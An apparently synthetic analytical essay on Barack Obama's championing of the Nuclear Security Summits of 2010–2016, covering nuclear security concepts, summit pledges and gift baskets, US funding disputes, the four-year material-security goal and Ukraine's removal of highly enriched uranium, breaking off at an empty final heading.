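# Presidential leadership and sherpa diplomacy in the Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016

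## The four summits and what they were for

The Nuclear Security Summits were four meetings, between 2010 and 2016, at which the leaders of about fifty countries tried to agree on how to keep the ingredients of nuclear weapons away from terrorists. US President Barack Obama proposed the first in a speech in Prague in April 2009, as a first step toward securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He hosted it in Washington a year later, attended the next two in Seoul and The Hague, and hosted the last in Washington in 2016. In *Nuclear Security Summits*, Gill (2019), who took part in the summits, calls nuclear security an obscure technical issue that nonetheless drew the biggest gathering of leaders in the United States since the San Francisco meeting on the UN Charter in 1945.

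### What nuclear security means

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access, illegal transfer and other malicious acts involving nuclear material, other radioactive substances or associated facilities. The threat comes from people who mean harm, such as thieves, smugglers and disloyal employees.

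Nuclear non-proliferation aims instead to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, mainly to more states. Disarmament means reducing and eventually abolishing the weapons states already have. Gill points out that even complete success at both would leave the security problem in place, because countries would still use nuclear and radioactive material for peaceful purposes.

Writers also often treat nuclear security and nuclear safety as synonyms, which the journal article *Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023) criticizes. Safety is about accidents, such as the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. A disgruntled worker's sabotage of a Belgian nuclear power plant in August 2014, which put it out of operation for months, was a security failure. Loukianova, in *Improving Nuclear Security*, points out that governments broadly agree on what a reactor accident would do, and that this agreement led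 to safety mandates and industry standards. Security has no universal mandatory standards, and governments and companies have been slow to share what they know because details of how a site protects itself are sensitive.

The leaders' joint text in 2010, the White House's *Communiqué of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* (2010), lists nuclear security as a separate goal alongside disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. According to Loukianova, the US sherpa (the senior official who prepares a summit for a leader) said the link between security and the three older goals was one of the difficulties in drafting it. Some governments argued that the few states with nuclear weapons were mainly responsible for securing nuclear material because they had most of it.

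### Why the material matters

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most commercial power reactors use fuel enriched to 5% or less. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and nuclear weapons generally need around 90%, according to the official Nuclear Security Summit 2016 glossary, *Commonly Used Terms*. Plutonium is very rare in nature but forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the highly radioactive spent fuel. Separated plutonium is the concern because this difficult industrial step has already been completed.

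Terrorists could not realistically enrich uranium or separate plutonium themselves, because this takes an industrial effort that, in Gill's account, only a state or a group with a state's backing could mount. Building a crude bomb from stolen highly enriched uranium (HEU) is a much smaller task. In a gun-type weapon, a charge fires one piece of U-235 into another so that together they reach critical mass, the amount that keeps a chain reaction going. The Hiroshima bomb worked this way, and its design was so simple that nobody had to test it first. A plutonium bomb is harder to build because conventional explosives must compress the core evenly. Much of the summits' business therefore concerned HEU, which a group would have to obtain before it could build a gun-type bomb.

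*The Nuclear Security Summits* (White House, 2016) puts the world's stock of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium at roughly 2,000 tonnes. *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016) gives 1,366 tonnes of HEU and 507 tonnes of plutonium, and estimates that military programmes hold about 83% of the total. That leaves some 320 tonnes in civilian hands, much of it at sites with far fewer guards than a weapons depot. The United States and the Soviet Union had sold HEU-fuelled research reactors around the world, and producers of medical isotopes also used HEU. The summits concentrated on this civilian share, so their practical work did not cover most of the world's weapons-usable material, although the 2010 communiqué affirmed that states must also secure the material in their weapons.

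The White House conceded that the likelihood of an attack was almost impossible to quantify. The IAEA database that Loukianova cites lists sixteen confirmed incidents of illegal possession of HEU or plutonium between 1993 and 2013, none of which led to an act of nuclear terrorism. Radioactive sources from hospitals and industry are a lesser but more common danger. They can be packed around ordinary explosives to make a "dirty bomb", which contaminates an area without a nuclear explosion.

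### What governments had built by 2009

Obama built on earlier US work to secure nuclear material abroad. In 1991 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons and weapons material, first in the former Soviet states and later elsewhere. At Bratislava in 2005, Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin expanded and sped up the work in Russia and set a 2008 deadline for security upgrades there. Tobey reports that by the end of 2008 US agencies had completed upgrades at 148 Russian weapons and material sites, and that US programmes had converted 52 research reactors in 30 countries from HEU to low-enriched fuel.

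Several multilateral arrangements had developed around these programmes. The G8 countries created the Global Partnership in 2002, at first as a ten-year, $20 billion effort to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every UN member to control such weapons and related materials. In 2006, the United States and Russia set up the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a voluntary partnership for training, exercises and shared practice that had 86 member countries by 2016. According to Loukianova, sixteen countries and Taiwan gave up all their weapons-usable material between 1992 and 2009.

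The technical remedies were familiar. An operator can convert a reactor to low-enriched fuel, ship unused highly enriched uranium (HEU) back to the country that supplied it, or dilute HEU until it is useless for a bomb. A government can fence and guard a site properly, vet the staff, and put radiation detectors at the border. Laura Holgate, who led the US preparations for all four summits, writes in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that the prescription was well understood but governments lacked the political will for hard and often expensive decisions.

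Holgate is not a neutral witness, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material mainly covered material in international transit. In 2005 its parties agreed to an amendment extending the duty of protection to material and facilities inside each country. The amendment could not take effect until two thirds of the parties had ratified it, and after four years it was far short of that number. Ratifications quadrupled after 2009, and it entered into force only in May 2016. Tobey, who had been a senior official at the US agency responsible for nuclear security work abroad, says that before the first summit many reactor conversions, removals of material and security upgrades were waiting for final approval, mostly for bureaucratic reasons. The Congressional Research Service, in *The March 2016 Nuclear Security Summit*, notes that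 not all countries saw the threat as realistic or urgent, which is why the Obama administration wanted to raise it directly with their leaders.

The diagnosis is incomplete because more political will alone would not have solved two problems. Some reactors were technically difficult to convert, and Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate, effective" security without defining those terms.

### The four meetings

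Holgate's team chose about fifty countries that together held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable material. Obama wanted a group that was small enough for a real discussion and had enough at stake, so the White House organized the meeting outside the United Nations. India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, took part. Iran and North Korea were not invited. At the first summit, a head of state or government led 38 of the 47 delegations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*.

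In the table, a "house gift" is a voluntary pledge by one country and a "gift basket" is a joint pledge by several.

| Date | City | Host leader | Countries | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 April 2010 | Washington | Barack Obama | 47 | Communiqué, work plan, first house gifts |
| 26–27 March 2012 | Seoul | Lee Myung-bak | 53 | Communiqué, house gifts, 13 gift baskets, first progress reports |
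| 24–25 March 2014 | The Hague | Mark Rutte | 53 | Communiqué, house gifts, 14 gift baskets |
| 31 March–1 April 2016 | Washington | Barack Obama | 52 | Communiqué, house gifts, 21 gift baskets, five action plans |

The six newcomers in 2012 were Azerbaijan, Denmark, Gabon, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania. Russia, the world's largest holder of nuclear material, was the country missing in 2016. The European Union, the IAEA and the United Nations attended all four summits, and Interpol joined them from the 2012 Seoul summit onwards.

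### What the summits produced

The communiqué is the joint statement that the leaders at a summit adopt by consensus. In 2010, they encouraged countries to convert reactors from HEU to low-enriched fuel "where technically and economically feasible". Getting 47 governments to agree to one text required qualifiers like this.

The 2010 summit also produced the only work plan of the series, which turns the communiqué into more specific steps. The White House's *Work Plan of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* covers measures from treaty ratification to guard training. It is longer than the communiqué but no more binding, and describes itself as a political commitment that states carry out voluntarily. For example, participating states "will consider, where appropriate," converting reactors that use HEU.

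House gifts were firmer because a single government could promise something that others could check. In 2010 Ukraine pledged to remove all the HEU on its territory, which the White House estimated was enough for about four bombs, and it completed the removal in 2012. Gifts could also be small, such as Norway's promise of $3.3 million over four years to the IAEA's nuclear security fund.

Gift baskets, which are joint statements by groups of willing countries, began in Seoul. An official told the Arms Control Association after the 2014 summit that they let countries go beyond the "least common denominator" of a consensus text. The best-known dates from The Hague, where the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands led a group of 35 states that pledged to meet the intent of the IAEA's otherwise voluntary security recommendations and, according to the Belfer Center's summary, to accept periodic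 peer reviews. The sponsors later opened the pledge to every IAEA member, and China, India and Jordan had joined by 2016. It remains a political commitment with no legal force.

National progress reports were meant to hold governments to their pledges. At Seoul, states reported on what they had done since Washington, and the Arms Control Association found that they had completed about 80% of their 2010 pledges. Like the pledges, the reports were voluntary, and they followed no common format. Seventeen states proposed a reporting template only in 2016.

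Because the 2016 summit ended the series in its existing form, the leaders adopted an action plan for each of five bodies that would carry on: the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol, the Global Partnership and the Global Initiative. In the IAEA plan, for instance, they backed a high-level meeting on nuclear security every three years. The plans set out what summit countries should pursue as members of these bodies, but each body still had to decide through its own procedures. *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns* (Reif and Horner, 2016) reported that Trevor Findlay, a specialist on the IAEA, found the plan for the agency "more wish list than action plan".

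Totals for these promises need careful handling because they plainly do not measure the same thing. For 2010, the Nuclear Security Summit 2016 website lists over 70 commitments by 32 countries, while the Arms Control Association lists 67 by 30 countries. The gap is much wider over the whole series: the White House counted more than 260 national commitments at the first three summits and nearly 90 at the fourth, while Holgate gives 935 "national commitments and institutional achievements". A pledge with a name and a date attached, like Ukraine's, is better evidence than any of these totals.

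### The question of influence

These documents were not binding, and governments faced no penalty for ignoring them. Yet governments moved nuclear material, changed laws and ratified treaties they had left unratified for years. One possible reason is Obama, who put his personal standing behind the process and stayed with it for six years. Other possible reasons are the fixed date of the next summit, the network of sherpas who met between summits, and the hosts in Seoul and The Hague, who had their own ideas about the agenda.

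Participants disagreed about whether the Nuclear Security Summits were an American project. The Arms Control Association's *From Sprint to Marathon*, on the 2014 meeting, argues that the national progress reports and other documents from The Hague suggest they were not. The earlier history does not settle who or what set the summits' agenda and pace, or whether the process could have run without Obama. Bush and Putin got a great deal done in Russia without a fifty-nation summit, and the G7 countries had held a summit with Russia on nuclear safety and security in Moscow as early as 1996, but the 2005 treaty amendment stalled until after Obama's speech.

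## What it means for a president to champion a summit process

A champion is a leader who proposes a diplomatic process, commits personal time and reputation to it, and stays with it across several meetings. Besides championing the Nuclear Security Summits, Obama started them, hosted two of them, and was unusually popular abroad when they began. An account that does not separate these factors may credit his commitment with results that came from his office or his popularity.

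Initiating a process takes only a proposal. The United States and Russia started the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, for example, but working groups of officials have done most of its work since. A host stages one summit, chairs its preparation and drafts its texts, and can then hand over to someone else. Convening power, the ability to get others to come to a meeting, comes mostly from the office, since a prime minister will usually travel overseas to meet a US president, whoever that is. Popularity belongs to the person, but a popular leader may use it for something else.

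Five parts of the role can be checked against the record: who had the idea, how much of their own time the leader spent on it, whether the leader used personal standing to bring in others, whether the leader's government funded the work, and whether the leader sustained the effort. The definition above does not include funding, and whether it should is the hardest question in Obama's case.

### Where the idea came from

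Obama came to the subject as a senator. In August 2005, on his first foreign trip in office, he and Senator Richard Lugar visited weapons storage and dismantlement sites in Russia, Ukraine and Azerbaijan. They then wrote a bill whose provisions President Bush signed into law in January 2007. A later Obama campaign advertisement said this work helped to "lock down loose nuclear weapons". PolitiFact's *Obama-Lugar measure included weapons of mass destruction* rated the statement true, but noted that most of the legislation dealt with conventional arms, notably shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. *Obama, Lugar Secure Funding for Implementation of Nonproliferation Law*, from Obama's Senate office, reports that a Senate committee provided $48 million for the initiative, including $36 million to destroy heavy conventional weapons. The law is therefore fairly weak evidence of an early interest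 in nuclear material.

A measure from September 2007 came much closer to the later summits. Obama and the Republican senators Chuck Hagel and Pete Domenici sponsored an amendment requiring the president to produce a plan for securing all weapons-usable material at vulnerable sites worldwide by 2012. The Senate approved it by unanimous consent, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. A version became law that December. According to Grossman (2008), in *Congress May Track Threat Reduction More Closely*, the plan had to include a responsible agency for each task, milestones, yearly cost estimates and a strategy for diplomacy. The amendment already had the global scope and the deadline of the Prague speech, more than a year before Obama became president. Tobey traces the idea of a four-year effort back further, to the Harvard researchers Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier. But the senators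 asked the Bush administration for a plan and did not propose a meeting of leaders.

Obama's campaign publicly proposed the summit on 16 July 2008 in a fact sheet, *Obama's New Plan to Confront 21st Century Threats* (2008). Under the plan, Obama would convene a summit in 2009 "and regularly thereafter" with the leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) and "other key countries". In a speech at Purdue University in Indiana the same day, *Remarks in West Lafayette, Indiana* (2008), he called nuclear terrorism the gravest danger the country faced and promised to lead a global effort to secure all loose nuclear material during his first term, though the prepared text does not mention a summit.

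Laura Holgate, one of about 200 people advising Obama's campaign on non-proliferation, later found in her notes a memo suggesting that he give a speech on nuclear security. She described it to the nuclear engineer Tatsujiro Suzuki in a 2018 interview, *Nuclear Security Policy of the Obama Administration*. The first draft proposed a summit of only the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Later drafts added "other interested countries", though Holgate did not know who had made the change. The change mattered because a meeting of those five nuclear-armed powers would have left out nearly all the countries with poorly guarded research reactors.

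*The 2010 Nuclear Security Summit at Washington* (Gill, 2020) instead attributes the idea to Obama himself. Holgate's version deserves more weight on this point because it rests on a document, although Obama may have raised the idea with his staff before anyone wrote it down. Either way, Obama chose to pursue it. The fact sheet contained more than twenty promises on nuclear, biological and cyber threats, and he could have dropped this one after taking office, but he put it in his Prague speech. Even if he did not invent the idea, he adopted it very early, which is more than most leaders do for a proposal from their advisers.

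### Time, and staying with it

Obama spent a good deal of public time on nuclear issues before the first summit. In September 2009, when the United States held the rotating presidency of the UN Security Council, he called and chaired a meeting of leaders. According to the White House, this was only the fifth summit-level meeting in the Council's history and the first chaired by a US president. Fourteen heads of state or government attended, and the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887. Most of the resolution concerned disarmament and the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, but it also endorsed the effort to secure vulnerable nuclear material within four years.

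Obama attended all four Nuclear Security Summits. The two in Washington required little travel, and the host's absence would have been embarrassing, so his attendance at Seoul and The Hague is better evidence of his persistence. In Berlin in 2013, early in his second term, he announced that he would host another summit, and at the close of the Hague summit he urged his colleagues to "sustain momentum so that we finish strong in 2016". Belgium's sherpa, Werner Bauwens, by contrast, told a conference in 2015 that he had "done four summits with four different Belgian leaders", and complained that such meetings lose momentum after a while. Obama's record as a champion of the summits is strongest on persistence, though a two-term American president has an advantage here over a prime minister who depends on a coalition.

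Obama had a much smaller part in designing the process. Holgate joined the staff of the National Security Council, the president's advisory body on foreign and security policy, in the summer of 2009, months after the Prague speech. She was to be sous-sherpa, the deputy who negotiates the substance, under Gary Samore as sherpa. She recalls receiving a thin file labelled "NSS" on arrival, along with responsibility for designing the initiative. In her interview with Suzuki, she said the file held "a couple of pieces of paper". (She dates the handover to July in the interview and to August in her later article.) The staff had little guidance beyond the speech, and she probably did not meet Obama until much later that autumn.

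Holgate and a few experts from the relevant agencies began by working out what results would justify bringing together presidents, prime ministers and kings, and which of them to invite. They then briefed the embassies in Washington. They also went to meetings of the IAEA and the Global Partnership, because many diplomats feared that the summit would compete with existing bodies. For every country on the guest list, US officials then asked what single step would do the most for nuclear security, such as ratifying a treaty, giving money to the IAEA, tightening a regulation or getting rid of material. The answers became a wish list for each government, which US embassies and senior officials pursued. Many of the house gifts at the summits came out of this work.

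The most productive part of the summits came largely from officials, who worked from a speech and an almost empty file. Apart from asking for a small group, Obama contributed mainly by being present, which no staff member could do for him. His presence also seems to have helped the staff. Holgate told Suzuki that leaders did not want to arrive "either ignorant or empty-handed", which gave the experts under them more authority at home.

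### Why the meeting had to be for leaders

Nuclear security is an odd subject for heads of government. It is technical, and officials far below them make most of the decisions. A summit also carries a risk, since a failure at the top can close off other routes to agreement. Tobey asked a senior US official who had attended all four summits why the administration had nonetheless chosen this format, and reports six reasons:

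1. Obama's personal popularity would attract other leaders and make a successful outcome more likely.
2. A summit could produce results within months, whereas treaties and formal international standards take years.
3. Repeated deadlines would cut through the red tape that was holding up projects already in progress.
4. Leaders preparing for a summit would examine nuclear security in their own countries and want something to announce, and the public would hear more about the problem.
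5. A meeting of leaders would underline that they bear a responsibility for nuclear material which they cannot delegate. The US team borrowed this principle from companies that hold such material, whose chief executives accept a similar duty.
6. International bodies such as Interpol and the IAEA would gain standing if their heads appeared alongside presidents and prime ministers.

Only the argument about popularity depended on Obama in particular. Any group of leaders with a scheduled meeting could have supplied most of the other benefits. Samore, who managed the summits for Obama during his first term, conceded much of this when he told Tobey that their main value was as an "action forcing event", meaning a fixed date on which leaders must have something to show. The official's reasons may be less independent of Holgate's account than they look. The official spoke of wanting to "empower,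 elevate, energize, and enhance" international bodies, and Holgate uses the same four verbs, so both were probably repeating the US team's shared explanation.

US officials tried to include in the 2016 communiqué the principle that leaders have a responsibility they cannot delegate. Other governments resisted, and the final text reads, "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility." Whatever effect Obama's standing had on attendance, it was not enough to secure a clear statement of a principle his team cared about, even at the fourth summit, which he hosted in Washington.

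### What the popularity figures can show

Tobey supports the argument about popularity with Pew Research Center surveys that asked people around the world whether they trusted the US president to "do the right thing in world affairs". Between 2008, Bush's last full year in office, and 2009, Obama's first, this confidence rose by an average of more than 38 points across 24 nations. In half of them, more than 70% of respondents had confidence in Obama.

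Confidence in the U.S. president rose sharply from Bush to Obama. Pew Research Center's *Confidence in Obama Lifts U.S. Image Around the World* (2009) covers 24 nations, including the United States, and the Palestinian territories, but Pew had surveyed only 21 countries in both 2008 and 2009. For Kenya and Israel, it compared Obama's rating with Bush's from 2007. The rise holds in the 21 countries, where median confidence was 17% for Bush and 71% for Obama.

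It is much harder to show that Obama's popularity abroad increased attendance. Pew surveyed ordinary people about world affairs in general in May and June 2009, but heads of government decided whether to attend the April 2010 summit in Washington. His popularity could have influenced them, because a leader whose voters admire Obama gains something from standing next to him. This is plausible for Germany, where 93% had confidence in Obama, and Japan, where 85% did. But these were close allies, and they might well have sent their leaders for a less popular president too.

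Russia, Pakistan and Israel also took part in 2010, although Obama's ratings there were low. Only 37% of Russians and 13% of Pakistanis had confidence in him, and in Israel he did no better than Bush had. Pakistan's prime minister, Yusuf Raza Gilani, met Obama in Washington. Kompas (2010) noted in its report on that meeting that anti-American feeling ran high among ordinary Pakistanis and that Congress had committed billions in new aid, so Pakistan plainly had reasons to come other than Obama's popularity.

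The surveys show that Obama was very popular, but they cannot show how his popularity affected the summits. That would require a comparison with a similar invitation from an unpopular US president, and there has been none.

Holgate's testimony is better evidence on this point, even though she was one of the organizers. She told Suzuki that most countries did not believe nuclear terrorism was a real threat. They went along "because we were giving them a chance to meet President Obama" and because they did not want to be left out of the conversation. Her account does not separate Obama's personal appeal from that of any US president, or from the fear of being left out, but it does support the claim that his standing brought people to the summits. It also means that many of them came without sharing his view of the danger, which Holgate thinks later limited what the summits could achieve in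 bodies such as the IAEA.

### The dispute over money

In the 2008 fact sheet, the campaign promised to increase funding by $1 billion a year so that governments could remove nuclear material from the world's most vulnerable sites within four years. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy, manages most US work of this kind. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2016), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, tracked the budget for the department's programmes to secure or remove nuclear and radiological material.

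The administration asked Congress for $889 million for the 2011 fiscal year to speed up the effort. It then asked for less every year: $822 million, $692 million, $663 million, $534 million, $513 million and, for 2017, $389 million. Even the largest request, which covered all of this work, was smaller than the yearly increase the campaign had promised. The comparison is not exact, because the Departments of Defense and State had related programmes of their own, but differences in accounting are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

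The 2017 request reached Congress in February 2016, a few weeks before the final summit. Tobey describes it as a cut of 24% from the previous year's appropriation. The Harvard report confirms this, with the following breakdown in millions of dollars:

| Programme | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 request | Change from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security upgrades abroad | 135 | 131 | 46 | −65% |
| Security of radioactive sources | 138 | 154 | 146 | −5% |
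| Converting reactors from HEU | 119 | 115 | 128 | +12% |
| Removing nuclear material | 69 | 115 | 69 | −40% |
| Total | 461 | 514 | 389 | −24% |

The 24% figure is correct, but it compares the request with 2016, which was a relatively good year. The request was about 15% lower than the 2015 level. Funding for removing material only fell back to its 2015 level, and funding for converting reactors rose. Cuts to security upgrades account for about two thirds of the net reduction, and Bunn and colleagues point out that the programme had not been so small since this kind of work began in the mid-1990s.

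Officials could also cite a smaller cut, the 6.8% planned for the NNSA's whole non-proliferation account, which includes research and plutonium disposal. A year earlier, the administration had requested a 5.6% increase in that account, as Reif and Horner reported.

Critics saw the request as a contradiction. Bunn told the Arms Control Association that proposing big cuts weeks before the summit was "a mistake that will undermine U.S. leadership". On the summit's opening day, John Tierney, a former congressman who ran the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, contrasted the cuts with Obama's description of nuclear terrorism as the greatest threat to national security. The Arms Control Association calculated in *On Nuclear Security, U.S. Must Put Its Money Where Its Mouth Is* that the NNSA would need another 17 years to help secure just under 4,400 buildings with dangerous radioactive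 sources, a target about half the previous one. These critics are not fully independent of one another. Tobey co-wrote the Harvard report he cites, and Bunn sat on the Arms Control Association's board.

The administration replied that many projects were complete, that work in Russia had ended, and that the NNSA still had unspent money from earlier years. Frank Klotz, the head of the NNSA, called the request "a hard-headed business decision".

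Bunn and colleagues accept that a major part of the long decline came from the suspension of nearly all nuclear security cooperation with Russia and the completion of earlier projects there. Belarus and South Africa had also declined to give up their HEU, which left less for the United States to pay for. But the 2016 budget already included no work in Russia, so the end of that work cannot explain the final cut of 24%.

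The claim that projects were complete conflicts with the NNSA's own forecasts. In 2013, the agency expected to spend $759 million on nuclear security in 2017, almost twice what the administration eventually requested. The 2015 forecast is a fairer comparison because it came after the break with Russia, but it was still more than $200 million above the request. A year before the request, the agency evidently did not expect so much of its work to end soon.

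The argument that unspent money explains the low 2017 request holds up better than its critics allow. Bunn and colleagues object that the administration also planned lower spending in later years, and give a planned total of $2.72 billion for 2017 to 2021. If that total covers the same programmes as the $389 million request for 2017, it leaves an average of about $580 million for each of the next four years, which is more than the 2016 budget. That pattern fits a one-year dip while the agency used up old balances. But $580 million is still well below the average of $730 million between 2009 and 2013, so the longer decline was real.

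Pressure also came from inside the department. Budget caps limited its total spending on national security, and the administration wanted a large increase for modernizing nuclear weapons, which competed with nuclear security for the same money. Yet Bunn and colleagues estimated that nuclear security took less than a thousandth of US national security spending, and even doubling it would barely have changed the defence budget. The administration could have protected the programmes if it had given them higher priority.

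### Attention without funds

Clear damage from the cuts is hard to find. Bunn and colleagues judge that tight budgets slowed some work but were "by no means the largest barrier to progress". Tobey cites a fall in reactor conversions, from 18 in one five-year period to 9 between 2009 and 2014. However, US spending on nuclear security peaked in those years, and some of the remaining reactors were technically hard to convert, so a lack of money is unlikely to have been the main cause.

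Many summit goals also cost Washington very little. A government needs political attention more than an American grant to ratify a treaty or rewrite its security rules. The surge in ratifications of the amended physical protection convention is the obvious example. Holgate was "shocked to discover" on arriving at the White House that the United States had not ratified the amendment itself. Even with political attention, it did so only in 2015, because Congress first had to pass legislation. For most of the summit process, US diplomats were pressing other countries to do something their own had not done.

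Someone has to pay to remove nuclear material from a country. Bunn and colleagues count 57 countries that have had weapons-usable material on their soil. Thirty have eliminated it, nearly always with US help. A president who offered only attention could have done little for a government that was willing to give up its uranium but could not afford to ship it.

A leader can therefore champion a summit process with attention rather than money, but only for work that other governments can do and pay for themselves. Cutting spending at home also weakens a host's position when asking others for more, as Bunn warned about US leadership, though he made that prediction before the summit and it is hard to test. Bunn and colleagues list complacency, political disputes, weak organizations and secrecy among the main obstacles that remained in 2016, alongside technical problems and cost. Attention from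 leaders could do more than money about most of these, which is the best defence of Obama's priorities. It does not excuse the missing billion, which he had promised in the same fact sheet as the summit.

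## The goal of securing all vulnerable material in four years

In Prague on 5 April 2009, Obama announced an international effort "to secure all vulnerable nuclear material around the world within four ...". According to Tobey, Bunn and Wier had proposed the four-year effort in *Securing the Bomb 2006*, a report for Harvard and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private organisation in Washington. Holgate worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative while advising Obama's campaign, so the idea could have reached him through her.

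Leaders at the first summit endorsed the goal a year later but did not settle what it covered or when the deadline was. Both questions affect any judgement of whether governments met it.

### What "secure", "vulnerable" and "all" meant

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the four-year effort twice. Its *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2010) reports that the National Security Council had a seven-page strategy to bring every site up to at least the IAEA's guidelines on physical protection. Under the definition in GAO's second audit, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), "vulnerable" material is HEU, plutonium or uranium-233 (another isotope that can fuel a bomb) at a site that does not follow those guidelines.

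The IAEA guidelines recommend stronger protection for larger and more dangerous stocks. The strictest level applies to 2 kg or more of separated plutonium, or to fresh HEU containing at least 5 kg of U-235. The guidelines are not binding, and US teams that visited sites with American-supplied material between 1994 and 2010 found that the host countries met them only about half the time. The IAEA revised the guidelines in January 2011, partway through the four-year period.

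US officials went beyond this definition. In 2010 they told GAO that any material usable in a bomb was inherently dangerous, so even stocks in rich countries might count as vulnerable. They also said that lasting security meant removing material, concentrating it at fewer sites and converting reactors. A well-guarded research reactor that still used HEU was therefore secure under the written definition but arguably not under the broader one.

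The public could not check progress against either version. The strategy referred to several hundred sites with significant amounts of material, most of which met the guidelines. It said "a large number" were most vulnerable but gave no figure. In early 2014, Duyeon Kim wrote in the Arms Control Association's *How to Sustain Nuclear Security* that the White House had still not publicly defined "vulnerable nuclear material".

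The goal of securing "all" vulnerable material raised the question of military stocks. The 2010 communiqué covered these stocks, but the summits did little about them. *Effective and Sustainable Global Nuclear Security* (Davenport, Smyser and Bernhard) summarizes a 2012 expert meeting where participants noted that most of the world's stock was non-civilian, but only about a quarter of the total was in active or retired warheads. Some participants wanted to look more closely at the military material outside warheads. Others thought it should be discussed in forums such as the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body in Geneva.

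US programmes reached some military sites, including 73 Russian warhead sites where the NNSA had improved security by 2010. But Russia kept American teams out of three major weapons facilities in closed cities, and the Chinese military, which controls most of China's weapons-usable material, showed little interest in talking. Russia, which had the world's largest stock of weapons-usable material, also declared at the 2010 summit that there were "no vulnerable nuclear materials or facilities in its territory". Because the goal covered only "vulnerable" material, a government could exempt itself by saying that its own was safe.

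### When the four years ended

The deadline has at least three readings:

- **January 2013.** This is the end of Obama's first term, the deadline in his Purdue speech.
- **April 2013.** This is four years after the Prague speech.
- **April 2014.** This is four years after the leaders in Washington endorsed the goal.

The administration used a different date. In 2011 the National Security Council told US agencies that the initiative would finish at the end of 2013, and GAO measured the results up to that point.

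A more basic dispute was whether there was a deadline. National Security Council officials told GAO in 2010 that Obama had not said the work would or should be complete within four years. They called his proposal a "forcing function" that would speed up existing US programmes, make agencies work together more closely and get other governments to take more responsibility. Their account is hard to reconcile with what he said in Prague, and especially with his Purdue promise.

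The official language had already softened a week before the first summit, when the White House (2010) said that 47 nations would have an opportunity to commit to steps "to pursue the goal". Kim observed that the White House soon replaced the word "goal" with "effort", and by February 2011 US officials were admitting that the work would take longer than four years. On the opening day of the Hague summit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2014) described the Prague speech as a call on the international community, which spread the responsibility more widely.

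A target can be useful even if its sponsors do not expect to meet it, provided it makes people work faster. The officials' account implies that the four-year goal should be judged by whether the pace of the work increased.

### How a summit date forces action

A four-year goal puts little pressure on an official in another country, because nobody has to answer for it on any particular day. A summit supplies that day, which is what Samore meant by an "action forcing event". The process has four steps:

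1. **Someone has to brief the leader.** Anne Harrington, a senior NNSA official, noticed that this educated whole governments. A president who needed to understand nuclear security needed a minister who understood it, and the minister needed informed staff.
2. **Officials look for unfinished business.** In preparing the brief, they ask ministries and agencies what is pending. They may find a reactor conversion that lacks one signature, or a treaty that nobody has sent to parliament. The wish lists from Washington told them where to look.
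3. **The leader wants something to announce.** A decision that could have waited another year now has to be ready by the date of the summit, and the leader's office has a reason to press for it.
4. **The next summit asks what happened.** The leader, or a successor, is expected to bring a progress report. By most accounts governments kept the majority of their pledges, though the counts differ.

Tobey points out that a country that guards its uranium better is safer whatever its neighbours do, while one that disarms or cuts its carbon emissions alone may put itself at a disadvantage. Leaders could therefore approve nuclear security projects at home without waiting for a bargain with fifty other governments.

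The method is much weaker when a government does not want the project. The NNSA hoped to help Russia move its nuclear material to fewer sites, and expected Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev to conclude an agreement to do so at their Moscow meeting in July 2009. But according to GAO, the Russian government reportedly rejected the agreement during its internal review.

### Ukraine's uranium

American and Ukrainian officials had been negotiating for many years over returning Ukraine's HEU to Russia, which had supplied it. At the Washington summit in April 2010, Ukraine's president promised to remove all of it by 2012. The United States offered technical and financial help in a joint statement, and the two governments then negotiated the details. GAO lists every shipment:

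| Date | Site | HEU (kg) | Type of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Kiev | 55.9 | Spent |
| December 2010 | Sevastopol | 25.0 | Fresh |
| December 2010 | Kharkiv | 16.0 | Fresh |
| December 2010 | Kiev | 9.7 | Fresh |
| March 2012 | Kharkiv | 108.6 | Fresh |
| March 2012 | Kiev | 19.4 | Spent |
| Total | | 234.6 | |

About two thirds of this was fresh fuel, which is more worrying because it lacks the intense radiation that makes recently used fuel dangerous to steal.

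The dates show both the strength and the limits of the summit's influence. The first shipment left only a month after the promise, but moving spent reactor fuel across a border takes much longer to arrange, so preparations must have begun before the summit. More than half of the total, 128 kg, left in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit. Ukraine's president had set 2012 as the deadline without specifying a month, so the most likely explanation for the March date is that both governments wanted to report success in Seoul.

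In *Nuclear Security Policy of the Obama Administration*, Holgate uses this case to argue that speed matters in itself. Ukraine was stable in 2010 and 2012, but in 2014 Russia seized Crimea, where Sevastopol lies, and fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine, with unrest in Kharkiv. If the negotiations had taken two more years, as they easily could have, the material might have been impossible to move.

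### Did the work speed up?

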